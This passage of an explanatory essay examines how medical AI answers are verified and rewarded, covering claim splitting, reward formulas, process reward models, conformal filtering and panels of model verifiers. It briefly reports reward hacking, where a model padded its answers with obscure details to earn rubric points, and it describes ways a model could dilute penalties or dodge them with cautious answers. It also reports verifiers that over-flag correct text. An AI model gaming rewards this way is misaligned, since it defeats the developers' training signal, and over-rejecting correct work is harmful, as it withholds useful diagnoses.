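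Joseph and colleagues think that a checker should report a gap in the evidence instead of forcing a verdict. In their study, the experts gave one verdict based only on the abstracts and could add another from their own clinical knowledge, so a reader could tell published evidence from professional opinion. But the experts' verdicts on the evidence agreed only slightly more often than chance, partly because people on Reddit had worded their claims vaguely. For example, one patient wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which the experts interpreted in different ways. Joseph and colleagues therefore want checkers to talk with people, as a doctor does, and ask what they mean.

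A checker that abstains too often is useless. In Ai and colleagues' test on nuclear physics claims, OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from scientific papers, abstained on 98% of the claims, while their own checker abstained on 36% and got 52% right. A developer could also use abstention to avoid blame for mistakes.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after the verdict. If nobody will review the answer before a patient acts on it, treating unsupported claims as unsafe is more defensible. But when a clinician will read the answer and can order a test, rejecting the claim discards a possible diagnosis, whereas reporting the gap shows the clinician what still needs checking. In that case, a list of the claims the search couldn't settle is more useful than an overall score.

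### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers also use these verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a checker marks down a claim, the model learns to stop making claims of that kind.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a reward of this type. Its checker looks up each atomic claim in clinical guidelines and similar sources and labels it Supported, Refuted or Uncertain. Refuted and Uncertain claims receive the same penalty:

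*R*(fact) = −(total weight of Refuted and Uncertain claims) ÷ (total weight of all claims)

The full reward is *R* = *R*(task) + *λR*(fact), where *R*(task) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer meets a rubric of criteria. The multiplier *λ* is close to 0 while *R*(task) is below 0.75 and close to 1 once *R*(task) passes 0.95, so the model learns to give useful answers before the penalty takes full effect.

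Suppose an answer meets every criterion and contains seven equally weighted claims, two of which are Uncertain. Its reward is about 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. If the model deletes the two claims and still meets the criteria, the reward rises to 1. For a well-known disease, the criteria would probably include the diagnosis, so deleting it would lower the reward. But nobody can write a criterion for a diagnosis that nobody has thought of. A correct new diagnosis would meet no criterion and would lower the reward as much as an invented one, so training would discourage both.

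Baichuan had a good reason to penalise Uncertain claims. Its previous model had learned to gain extra rubric points by adding ever rarer clinical details, which made hallucinations more likely. Without this penalty, a model could learn to fill its answers with statements too obscure for anyone to check. A smaller penalty would do less harm to true new claims but would also deter invented ones less, and no penalty can treat the two differently while the checker gives them the same label.

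The report does address two other ways a model could exploit the reward. If the penalty depended only on the proportion of bad claims, a model could dilute it by adding many true but trivial statements. It could also avoid the penalty by giving short, cautious answers. To prevent dilution, Baichuan merges claims that mean the same thing and weights the rest so that errors in the main diagnostic statements are penalized more. To discourage overly cautious answers, it uses *λ*. However, the weight measures how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the answer, which is at best a rough guide to its clinical importance. And if the weights work as intended, the model will be penalized more for an unsupported diagnosis than for an unsupported aside, even though in a difficult case the diagnosis is often the part that goes beyond the literature.

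The research group MedARC is building an open-source version of this checker, which labels claims as supported, unsubstantiated or unclear. It plans to use the verdicts as either a reward or a filter for training data. Filtering could have much the same effect as the reward, but earlier, because it could remove a text with a correct new idea before a model learned from it. Usefully, the database will store the date of each verdict, so someone could recheck a claim after new research appears.

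Verifiers that find fault too easily would add to the problem. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half containing one error. The models often flagged correct texts, a tendency He and colleagues call over-criticism. Their figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 75% of the correct texts. This rose to about 84% when several copies of the model debated each text. He and colleagues suggest that an agent in a debate makes a visible contribution by proposing a new error but adds little by agreeing that a text is fine. The test set excluded texts that every model in an initial group judged correctly, so false alarms would be less common on ordinary material.

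DeepSeek-R1's false alarms fell considerably, to about 49%, when it was given three passages from the same collection as the test texts. Authoritative but less closely related passages from journals and guidelines helped less and caused it to locate fewer of the real errors, apparently because they made it more willing to accept what it read. A verifier judging a new diagnosis would have only loosely related passages, so it could wrongly reject the diagnosis or accept it without good reason. A reward based on its verdict would then train a model on that mistake.

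## What is lost when a diagnosis is split into separate claims

A checker with perfect retrieval that judged every claim correctly could still pass a wrong diagnosis, because whether a diagnosis is right depends partly on things that no single claim contains. Splitting an answer can remove the reasoning that connects the claims and the comparison between diseases. Splitting also can't produce a claim about a disease that the answer never mentions.

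### The missing "because"

Suppose a doctor writes that a patient has a rash because she took penicillin. A program that splits this sentence may return two claims, that the patient has a rash and that she took penicillin, and her chart confirms both. If the rash appeared the day before her first tablet, the doctor's sentence is false, but both claims are still true. The error is in the word "because", which marks an inferential step, a move from premises to a conclusion that can fail even when every premise is true.

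In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how much verifiers lose when connected claims are separated. They used 276 answers to medical questions, about half of them asked by consumers and half written in the style of licensing exams. Physicians had already labelled 5,755 atomic claims from these answers as true or false for Kim and colleagues' study of retrieval. Six annotators merged claims that a reader couldn't judge separately, which left 2,524 snippets. For example, one answer included the claims that a negative antibody test doesn't necessarily rule out a past hepatitis A infection and that the antibodies may become undetectable after a while. The annotators merged these claims because the second is the reason for the first.

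GPT-5.4 then judged the separate claims and the snippets using the knowledge stored in its weights, without seeing the rest of the answer. The table gives its F1 score for detecting false statements. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Relation between the claims | Snippets | F1, separate claims | F1, snippets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of properties of one thing | 1,008 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.059 |
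| Causal or conditional chain | 225 | 0.304 | 0.387 | 0.083 |
| Conclusion with its premises | 321 | 0.391 | 0.442 | 0.051 |
| None (a claim that stands alone) | 617 | 0.303 | 0.384 | 0.081 |

Among the merged claims, the gain was largest for causal and conditional chains, which lose a "because" or an "if" when a program splits them. But claims that stand alone gained almost as much, even though the annotators had not merged them. The annotators had also reworded each snippet to make sense by itself, and clearer wording helps a verifier too. To separate the two effects, Iqbal and colleagues reworded the atomic claims without merging them. Rewording alone produced 94% of the gain for unmerged claims but only 25% for causal and conditional chains, so most of the gain on the chains came from merging the claims.

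A verifier can also recover the connection by reading the whole answer. On the 45 answers set aside for testing, GPT-5.4 scored 0.351 on separate claims and 0.451 on snippets. When it could also see the question and the full answer, it scored 0.491 on both. Searching the web and PubMed for up to five rounds raised the score only to 0.497. The weaker GPT-4o did worse when it could see the full answer, and its score on snippets fell from 0.354 to 0.135, apparently because it gave nearly every statement the same verdict.

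The benchmark may well understate how often the "because" connecting two claims is wrong. Physicians judged the atomic claims but not the links between them. The annotators came from biomedical language processing and could see the physicians' labels as they worked, so they could easily have passed a snippet in which every claim was true but the connection was false.

Each snippet also received two labels, one for whether it was correct in general and one for whether it was correct for the patient. The labels differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%, mostly in the exam-style cases. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a two-week trial of clozapine, an antipsychotic, which may be reasonable in general but too short for a patient whose illness has not responded to other drugs. Their percentages imply that about 100 of the 124 were instead false in general but true for the patient. An example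 would be "The next step is clozapine", which is wrong for most people with schizophrenia but right for someone who has not responded to two other drugs. If a program separates that claim from the patient's history, a checker could find a guideline that contradicts it and reject correct advice.

### True statements in a false order

The order of events matters in the penicillin example, and lists of separate claims often lose it. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark, MontageLie, to test whether checkers detect a changed order. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model divided each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account as if they had happened in the shuffled order. In one example, a man's violence came before his partner left him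 and went out with someone else. The false account puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence, though each event did happen.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored a true account higher than a false one, where chance is 50%. FActScore, which checks each atomic claim separately, scored 50.45%. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o mini read and graded the whole account, scored 64.23%. Their own checker, DoveScore, multiplies the share of events that are correct by a score for how well their order matches the source. It scored 65.25% overall, but only 57.87% on the hardest accounts, where between 5% and 15% of the pairs of events were out of order. In a medical history, reversing a single pair can make penicillin look like the cause of a rash that began before the patient took it.

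These were stories rather than medical records. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better at reading whole accounts. A better model is unlikely to help FActScore much, because the true and false accounts break down into nearly the same claims.

### How an average hides a weak step

Even when a splitter keeps the inferential step and writes it down as a claim, the score can hide it. Suppose that the argument for a diagnosis has six premises, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, and one inferential step with a 0.5 probability of holding. The expected score is the average of the seven:

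(6 × 0.99 + 0.5) ÷ 7 = 0.92

If the splitter drops the step, the expected score rises to 0.99. But the argument holds only if all seven parts do, and if errors in them are independent, the probability of that is

0.99⁶ × 0.5 = 0.47

Assuming independence makes little difference here. The argument can't be more probable than its least probable part, so the upper limit is 0.50. The parts' chances of failure add up to at most 0.56, so the lower limit is 0.44.

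Extra premises widen the gap between the score and the argument. With twenty premises instead of six, the average rises to 0.97 while the probability that the whole argument holds falls to 0.41. A long, well-referenced answer can therefore score higher than a short one and give the doctor less reason to accept its conclusion. (The diagnosis itself may still be right, since people sometimes reach true conclusions by bad arguments.)

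A checker could instead fail the whole answer if any claim is false. This suits an argument in which every part is necessary, but it is too strict for an answer that contains a harmless mistake. Iqbal and colleagues tried five rules for combining verdicts and found that the choice of rule could change which method looked better. On one dataset, snippets lost their advantage under a rule that failed an answer only if every unit in it was false. No rule for combining verdicts can account for a step that the splitter left out.

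### Weighing the findings

Multiplying the parts together makes sense when each one is necessary. Diagnosis often works differently, because each finding makes a disease somewhat more or less probable and no single finding has to be present. Doctors express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the patient has the disease than if not. If the findings are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it, the ratios can be multiplied:

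odds after the findings = odds before × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × *LR*₃

If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 patients of this kind, the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9,999 before any findings. Three findings with likelihood ratios of 20, 15 and 10 together multiply those odds by 3,000. The odds are then 3,000 to 9,999, a probability of 23%.

The calculation changes if the findings overlap. Suppose everyone who has the first finding also has the second, as when a doctor lists a patient's macrocytic anaemia and then lists anaemia as a separate finding. The second finding adds no information, so its ratio of 15 is left out, the remaining ratios multiply to 200, and the probability is only 2%. In general, the second ratio must be measured in patients who already have the first finding, and the third in patients who have both.

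| Ratio of the second finding, given the first | All three ratios multiplied | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent) | 3,000 | 23% |
| 4 (partial overlap) | 800 | 7% |
| 1 (pure repetition) | 200 | 2% |

Dependence can also raise the probability of the disease. If two findings hardly ever occur together in people without it, seeing both is stronger evidence than their separate ratios suggest, and the probability is higher than 23%.

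All three ratios might be published, perhaps in three different papers, and a checker could confirm each one. But to learn how the findings depend on one another, researchers must record all three findings in the same patients, including many who don't have the disease. For a disease with a few dozen reported cases, quite possibly nobody has done this. A checker could then verify every number in the answer and still not know whether the chance of the disease is remote or close to one in four.

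### Ranking diseases against one another

A differential diagnosis also requires a comparison between diseases. For two diseases *A* and *B*, the comparison is

P(*A* | findings) ÷ P(*B* | findings) = [P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*)] × [P(findings | *A*) ÷ P(findings | *B*)]

Suppose 90% of patients with *A* have this set of findings and only 9% of patients with *B* do, but *B* is fifty times as common. The findings favour *A* by ten to one, but *B* is still five times as probable. Suppose also that two answers describe both diseases correctly, but one lists *A* first and the other lists *B* first. Their claims about the diseases are identical, so if the splitter ignores the order of the list, both answers get the same score, even though only the one that lists *B* first has the right order.

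The copper and VEXAS answers from 2019 had the same problem. Both diseases can cause vacuoles in marrow cells, but that doesn't show which one better explained all of the man's findings.

### Diagnoses that the answer never mentions

Metrics like FActScore don't penalize omissions, so a differential that accurately describes five wrong diseases but leaves out the right one could score 100%.

Most of the danger in medical advice from AI appears to come from omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on real electronic consultations, in which physicians at an academic medical centre had written to specialists for advice. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), recommendations from 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of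 cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The recommendations were about how to manage patients, so the 80% figure isn't a rate of missed diagnoses. But it suggests that a perfect claim checker would have had nothing to flag in most of the severe errors.

Some benchmarks score omissions separately. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from what an answer leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios and 4 on one, so a good average would be a poor predictor of its score on the next case.

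To score an omission, somebody has to decide what the answer should have contained. Experts can do this for an exam question or a past consultation, as they did in writing the required statements for Kim and colleagues' study. For a new patient, a list of required diseases would itself be a differential diagnosis, and whoever wrote it could miss the same disease. Leaving out a disease also isn't an error in itself, since every good differential leaves out thousands.

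### DeepRare's references and its diagnoses

DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, shows that a diagnosis can be wrong even when the sources cited for it are good. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. It first converts a patient's signs and symptoms into standard terms. A language model then directs searches of the literature, disease catalogues and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, and drafts a list of diseases. The system looks up each disease on the list and reconsiders it. If it rules out all of them, it starts again with a wider search. The output is a ranked list with an explanation for each disease and links to the sources.

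In tests without genetic data, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first 57.18% of the time, averaged over datasets. The next best system, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 33.39%. DeepRare's results ranged from 78% on 40 cases taken from research papers to 29% on 1,875 Boston hospital records, whose patient descriptions were messier.

The version published in *Nature* in February 2026, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, reports in its abstract that experts agreed with 95.4% of the system's reasoning chains, and presents this as confirmation that the chains are valid. But the experts judged only the references. Ten physicians who specialise in rare diseases reviewed 180 cases, with three physicians to each case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis, so a sound paper about the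 wrong disease could count as accurate if the system had diagnosed that disease. The rating didn't cover whether the references together justified the diagnosis, or whether another disease fitted the patient better.

The 95.4% comes from a sample of 180 cases that physicians reviewed, while the 57% is an average over results from thousands of cases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how many well-referenced diagnoses were wrong. Still, the physicians probably accepted references for some wrong diagnoses. Otherwise, the system would have to have been right in nearly all of the 180 cases to reach 95.4%, far above its usual accuracy. They did reject some references for wrong diagnoses, because Zhao and colleagues report that these diagnoses sometimes led the system to irrelevant sources.

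Other writers have treated the agreement as a measure of the reasoning's quality. The review *AI agents in clinical practice* cites slightly different figures, 95.2% agreement on 50 complex cases, and suggests that such reasoning may approach the validity of a specialist's review. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) also praises the links between evidence and reasoning, but adds that the system's clinical impact is not yet proven.

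DeepRare's failures are better evidence about its reasoning. Three specialists classified 200 randomly chosen cases in which the system's top five diagnoses did not include the right disease.

| Main reason for the failure | Share of the 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 41.0% |
| Chose a disease that looks like the right one | 38.5% |
| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 15.5% |
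| Stated a false fact | 2.5% |
| Misused a source | 2.5% |

Only ten of the 200 failures fell into the last two categories, the ones a claim checker looks for. The table gives one reason per case, so other answers may also have contained false statements, but correcting those wouldn't necessarily have produced the right diagnosis. In the largest category, the system sometimes gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer. A checker would confirm both results if they were in the patient's chart.

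Symptoms alone were often not enough to tell the lookalike diseases apart. DeepRare frequently confused a developmental disorder caused by changes in the CTCF gene with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, another genetic disorder of development. Among 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai for whom genetic data were available, adding the data raised the share with the correct disease ranked first from 39.9% to 69.1%.

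Physicians often omitted the right disease too. Zhao and colleagues gave five experienced rare-disease physicians the same standardised descriptions of 163 Xinhua patients that DeepRare received. DeepRare's five suggestions omitted the right disease for 21.5% of the patients, and the physicians' lists omitted it for 34.4% on average. The physicians could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, which probably raised their figure somewhat. Even so, a doctor reading such a list won't reliably notice which disease is missing.

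DeepRare would miss diseases that nobody has described yet. It matches the name of each proposed disease to an entry in Orphanet or OMIM, two catalogues of known diseases, and discards any proposal without a close match. This is a reasonable defence against invented diseases, but researchers describe roughly 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year. In 2019, before VEXAS was described, a system with this rule would have discarded it or replaced it with the most similar disease in the catalogues.

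### Writing the missing step as a claim

A defender of decompose-then-verify could reply that the splitter is at fault and the method is sound. A better splitter would return a third claim from the doctor's sentence, that the penicillin caused the rash. This is one assertion that somebody could judge true or false, so it is an atomic claim. So is a ranking ("VEXAS is more probable than copper deficiency"), and even a claim of completeness ("no disease missing from this list is more probable than the ones on it").

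This reply is good and may be enough for familiar links. Medical references explain why a negative antibody test doesn't rule out an old hepatitis infection, so a checker that receives the two statements as one claim can look up the link between them. Developers have little reason to use a splitter that discards such links.

Claim 6 of the imagined VEXAS answer is a harder test. It attributed everything wrong with the man to one acquired mutation in an X-linked gene. The answer stated this conclusion but not the step that led to it, which a splitter could write as: if claims 1 to 5 are true, then one acquired mutation in an X-linked gene is the best explanation of this man's illness. In 2019, a search for this sentence would have found no more than a search for claim 6 itself. Writing the step down makes it visible and includes it in the score, but retrieval still can't determine whether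 it is correct.

The step needs a verifier that reads the premises and judges whether they support the conclusion. A careful verifier should have judged the support weak here, because the premises didn't point specifically to the X chromosome. The conclusion was still true, so the doctor would have learned from this verdict how good the argument was, but not whether the man had the disease.

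## Checking reasoning steps without sources

A verifier can find some errors from the case and the answer alone, without searching the literature. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain of reasoning about a tumour that cites an alpha-fetoprotein blood test result that isn't in the case. Two later steps rely on the invented result, yet the chain still reaches the right diagnosis, immature teratoma. Checking only the diagnosis would miss the error, but comparing each step with the case would catch it. A verifier can also catch a wrong sum, or a step that contradicts an earlier one. These checks work the same way on a novel synthesis as on a textbook answer. It is much harder to judge whether true premises support a conclusion that nobody has drawn before.

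### Arguments as trees and graphs

*Iterative Tree Analysis for Medical Critics* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes VITAL, a system from Baichuan that keeps the links between claims by arranging them in a tree. A language model extracts a claim and searches for evidence. If the evidence doesn't settle the claim, the model breaks it into smaller claims that bear on it, for instance moving from a symptom and a drug down to organs, cells and molecules, and searches for evidence on each one. It then works back up the tree. At each level, it uses the verdicts on the smaller claims, and the reasons for them, to determine whether the claim above them holds.

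VITAL depends on sources because it searches the literature for the claims at the bottom of the tree. Higher up, the model can accept a claim that no passage states if it judges that the smaller claims justify it. If VITAL had checked the imagined copper diagnosis from 2019, it could have found support for the claims about copper and collagen but little for the step from weakened to inflamed cartilage. The tree would then have shown the doctor where the argument was weakest. A tree for the VEXAS answer would also have exposed a weak step, and the doctor would still have had to choose between the two diagnoses.

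To test VITAL, Huang and colleagues took medical texts from US National Institutes of Health websites and had a language model falsify some of the claims. VITAL's accuracy averaged 87.8% across the unaltered texts and six categories of falsified ones. The next most accurate method, LongFact, which searches Google repeatedly, averaged 77.8%. VITAL's accuracy was lowest on false claims about diagnosis, at 78.4%.

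Much of this lead may come from writing claims that make sense on their own, rather than from the tree. VITAL's F1 score fell from 88.6 to 73.2 when Huang and colleagues gave it claims extracted in FActScore's style. The falsified claims came from published text, so the literature was usually enough to judge them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the model judges a conclusion that hasn't been published.

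Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, use a graph to train a model instead of to check its answers. They started with about 10,000 cases whose answers were known. For each case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation that ended in the right answer, and three other models converted it into links such as "biopsy confirms diagnosis of invasive ductal carcinoma". A program kept the links that at least two models had found, traced them back from the answer to the findings, and removed shortcuts. If the graph led from A to B to C, for example, the program deleted any direct link from A to C. The model in training then earned a reward for reproducing this reference graph:

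*R*(reasoning) = 0.5 × *R*(concepts) + 0.3 × *R*(links) + 0.2 × *R*(chain)

*R*(concepts) measures how closely the model's concepts match those in the graph. *R*(links) is the share of the graph's links that the model reproduced, and *R*(chain) is the share that it reproduced in one connected piece. The trained 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 31.55% of a set of open-ended questions from published case reports, compared with 19.06% for the best rival medical model of that size. Most of the improvement came from an earlier training stage, on explanations rewritten from the graphs, after which the model scored 28.65%.

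None of the three parts of the reward measures whether a step follows from its premises. Adding a false step does not lower the reward, but a sound argument gets a lower reward if it takes a different route from the reference. The program also builds the graph backwards from a known answer, so it cannot build one for a diagnosis that is still in doubt.

Mu and colleagues did assess the reasoning directly, but with a separate rubric. Three language models used it to score the reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria. The top score for faithfulness to the evidence requires "no extrapolation beyond the given evidence". This is a sensible guard against invention, such as the made-up troponin result in the rubric's example of a zero. But a novel synthesis has to go beyond the case. Nothing in the 2019 patient's chart mentioned a mutation, so the VEXAS answer would have lost marks for proposing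 one, even though it was right. The top score for logical coherence also requires the conclusion to follow necessarily from the evidence, which few diagnoses do.

Raters using the rubric can still catch faults that a claim checker would miss. In one case, the model AlphaMed-8B correctly diagnosed a rare skin reaction to water. It named the disease in its third step, before weighing the evidence, and later presented the same diagnosis as its conclusion. A human expert gave it 2 for faithfulness and 0 for coherence because the argument was circular. The expert didn't need a publication to see this, so could have seen it just as easily if the disease had been new.

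### Process reward models

A process reward model reads a chain of reasoning and scores each step for how likely it is to be correct. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained one from Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At the end of step *i*, the model assigns probabilities to a plus sign (correct) and a minus sign (incorrect), and the step's score *r*ᵢ is the probability of the plus. The whole chain gets the score of its weakest step:

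*R*(chain) = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ)

Using the minimum score instead of the average prevents strong premises from hiding a weak step. The earlier argument, with six strong premises and one doubtful inferential step, would score 0.50 instead of 0.92. But the minimum only helps if the model has learned to give the weak step a low score, which depends on its training labels.

Paying physicians to label every step is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce labels automatically. In an earlier method, a model completes the argument several times from a given step onwards. The step's label is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer, so two out of eight gives 0.25. A more lenient version labels the step fully correct if even one attempt succeeds. Yun and colleagues point out that labelling steps this way penalises sound steps in hard cases, where the model reasons well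 at first but doesn't reach the answer. The penalty would be greatest for a novel synthesis, because if no attempt reached the new conclusion, every step towards it would get a zero.

A large language model labeled Med-PRM's training data by marking each reasoning step right or wrong, using the question, the correct answer and retrieved documents. The training data cost less than $20. The trained reward model receives the question, the documents and the reasoning, but not the correct answer. Yun and colleagues used it to help choose among up to 64 chains of reasoning per question, and reached an average accuracy of 73.5% on seven medical benchmarks. Llama 3.1 alone scored 64.8%, but part of the gain came from extra training for the model that wrote the chains.

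Using the correct answer to label reasoning steps works for exam questions, but not for a synthesis whose truth nobody knows. A reward model can help with such a synthesis only if it has learned to recognize bad reasoning in general. MedPRMBench offers some evidence on this. To build it, Zheng and colleagues had language models plant errors of 14 types in correct chains of reasoning, and 86 physicians then reviewed the results. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,870 questions and tested it on 6,500 others. The table shows how often the model flagged a faulty step, for the error types it detected best and worst.

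| Planted error | Share of faulty steps flagged |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Dismissal of alternatives | 96.8% |
| Distracting detail | 95.5% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Replaced medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The model was good at detecting errors in what was written but much worse at detecting omissions. This is discouraging for novel syntheses, because their weak point is often a missing reason. The VEXAS answer, for example, gave no reason to suspect the X chromosome in particular. The model probably performs worse outside the benchmark, since the same procedure planted the errors in the training and test questions. When two physicians independently labelled the same chain, they agreed on only 84.7% of steps.

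The model's medical training helped it check mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench, which measures the ability to find the first error in a mathematical solution, without training it on any labelled mathematics. It scored 55.3, compared with 10.8 before the medical training. However, the best reward model trained on mathematics found only 31.7% of the faulty medical steps. Some of the skill seems to be general, but checking medical steps also requires medical knowledge, and the knowledge needed to check a new synthesis may not exist yet.

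Existing verifiers also raise many false alarms. Med-PRM flagged 83.8% of the faulty steps in MedPRMBench, but it flagged correct ones so often that its overall score was 56.1 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4, the highest of the 20 general and medical models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as critics. QwQ-32B flagged 85.7% of the faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones in the same chains. A doctor would learn almost nothing if such a verifier rejected a new diagnosis, because it also rejects most correct steps.

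### Deleting claims to meet an error rate

Conformal methods delete an answer's least certain claims so that the remaining claims are all correct in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) builds on a calibration procedure that works as follows, in an example with 99 past questions and a target of 90%.

1. Split the model's answers to the 99 questions into claims, and give each claim a confidence score, for example by comparing it with other answers that the model gives to the same question.
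2. Have people mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims above it.
4. Sort the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
5. When the model answers a new question, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff.

In general, with *n* past answers and a tolerated error rate *α*, the cutoff is number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) in the sorted list, rounded up. The method then guarantees that

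1 − *α* ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

or between 90% and 91% in this example. The reasoning is simple. The new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, though nobody knows it. If the new question is like the old ones, that cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The confidence scores don't even have to be good. Poor scores only force the method to delete more.

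Deleting claims one at a time can remove a claim that a later step needs. In a mathematical example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the older method removed one of two expressions for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which set "these" equal. They call an answer coherently factual if a reader could deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and a claim can stay only if everything it depends on stays too. Calibration uses connected parts of the graph instead of single claims. On mathematical problems, the method achieved 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

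This is harder to apply to diagnosis than to mathematics, because a diagnosis is usually only the best explanation of the findings, whereas a solution to an equation follows from the steps before it. Nobody could have deduced either VEXAS or copper deficiency from the 2019 patient's chart. A filter that required deduction would have deleted both diagnoses and kept only background facts, which would have been true and coherent but no help to the doctor. Even a filter that deletes everything meets the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

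A looser standard, such as "a reasonable physician would accept this step", might keep more diagnoses. But the guarantee would then cover only what physicians accept, which may be wrong for a new disease.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that, roughly, the new case could have been any of the cases in the combined set. A hospital that calibrated the method on common illnesses would have no guarantee for a patient whose illness has never been described. Even if the calibration set included such patients, the 90% would be an average over all patients. If they made up 5% of patients, every one of their filtered answers could contain an error and the method would still meet the target, as long as about 95% of the other patients' answers had none.

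Rubin-Toles and colleagues cite work that extends the guarantee to particular groups of questions, but each group needs calibration cases with known answers. For undescribed diseases, the closest substitute would be old records of patients whose disease was named later, such as men who had VEXAS in 2019. But the training data of a model trained since 2020 probably includes VEXAS, so the model's confidence in those cases would be a poor guide to its confidence about a disease missing from that data.

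### How much agreement is worth

The confidence scores in step 1 often come from asking a model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, a measure that became well known in 2024, turns the spread of its answers into a number. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count, and computes

*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*)

where *p*(*m*) is the share of answers with meaning *m*. If ten answers about the 2019 patient all blame copper deficiency, *H* is 0. If five blame copper, three blame relapsing polychondritis and two blame an acquired mutation, *H* is about 1.5.

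A high value is a useful warning that the model may be guessing. A low value means only that the model is consistent, and in the first case it would have been consistently wrong. In the second case the right idea came last, so a majority vote would have discarded it. New ideas may often be in the minority, because a model's most frequent answer tends to be the one most familiar from its training.

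Researchers often publish several papers on a single trial, and the later ones add detail but don't add another trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (October 2026) showed models a medical claim with initial evidence, such as the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They then added a second report and asked for an overall judgement, including whether the new report was independent corroboration. When the second report was a later analysis of the same trial, GPT-5.5 called it independent in all 15 of its responses, five for each of three drug treatments. Repeating the question and checking whether the answers agreed would not have revealed the mistake.

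The mistake matters for any argument that combines evidence. If a trial's result has a likelihood ratio of 10, a verifier that counts two reports of it as separate trials multiplies the odds by 100 instead of 10. Checking each report separately wouldn't reveal the error, because both reports are accurate. When Krishna and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 two reports and asked which came from an independent trial, it was right all 30 times.

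Repetition also did little to improve step verification. In MedPRMBench, combining five verdicts from each of four leading models raised their scores by at most 0.87 points. Zheng and colleagues also tested their reward model by using it to choose among 64 candidate answers to exam questions. Picking the answer with the best score did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by score beat the simple vote in all six, but by no more than 1.1 points.

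Using a panel of different models seems safer than relying on one, but how much safer depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about 20% of claims. Three models would all be wrong about 0.2³ = 0.8% of claims if their errors were independent, and 20% if they erred on exactly the same claims. The middle column below assumes that 10% of claims mislead every model, and that each model also errs independently on one in nine of the rest.

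| Models on the panel | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, half of errors shared | All wrong, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

Adding models hardly helps once shared errors dominate. Shared errors matter most when a claim is initially improbable, as a new diagnosis usually is. Suppose a diagnosis has a 10% chance of being right and three models accept it, each of which wrongly accepts 20% of false diagnoses and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the probability that the diagnosis is right rises to 88%. If half of their errors are shared, it rises to 41%, and if their errors are identical, it rises to 31%, the same as when a single model accepts the diagnosis.

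Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some errors. Krishna and colleagues' results include a clear case. For a claim about lung cancer treatment, GPT-5.5 counted a second report from the same trial as independent in four of five responses, and Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, from three other companies, did so in all five. A panel of these four models would have endorsed the mistake. This was only one claim, and three of the models are small, so it doesn't show how often models share errors in general.

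GPT-5.5 and Ministral stopped making errors on this claim when instructed to group reports by trial, and they still counted a trial that really was independent. Qwen and Gemma continued to make the mistake every time. Developers can write such an instruction only for an error they already know about, and a panel's unanimous verdict doesn't alert them to one.

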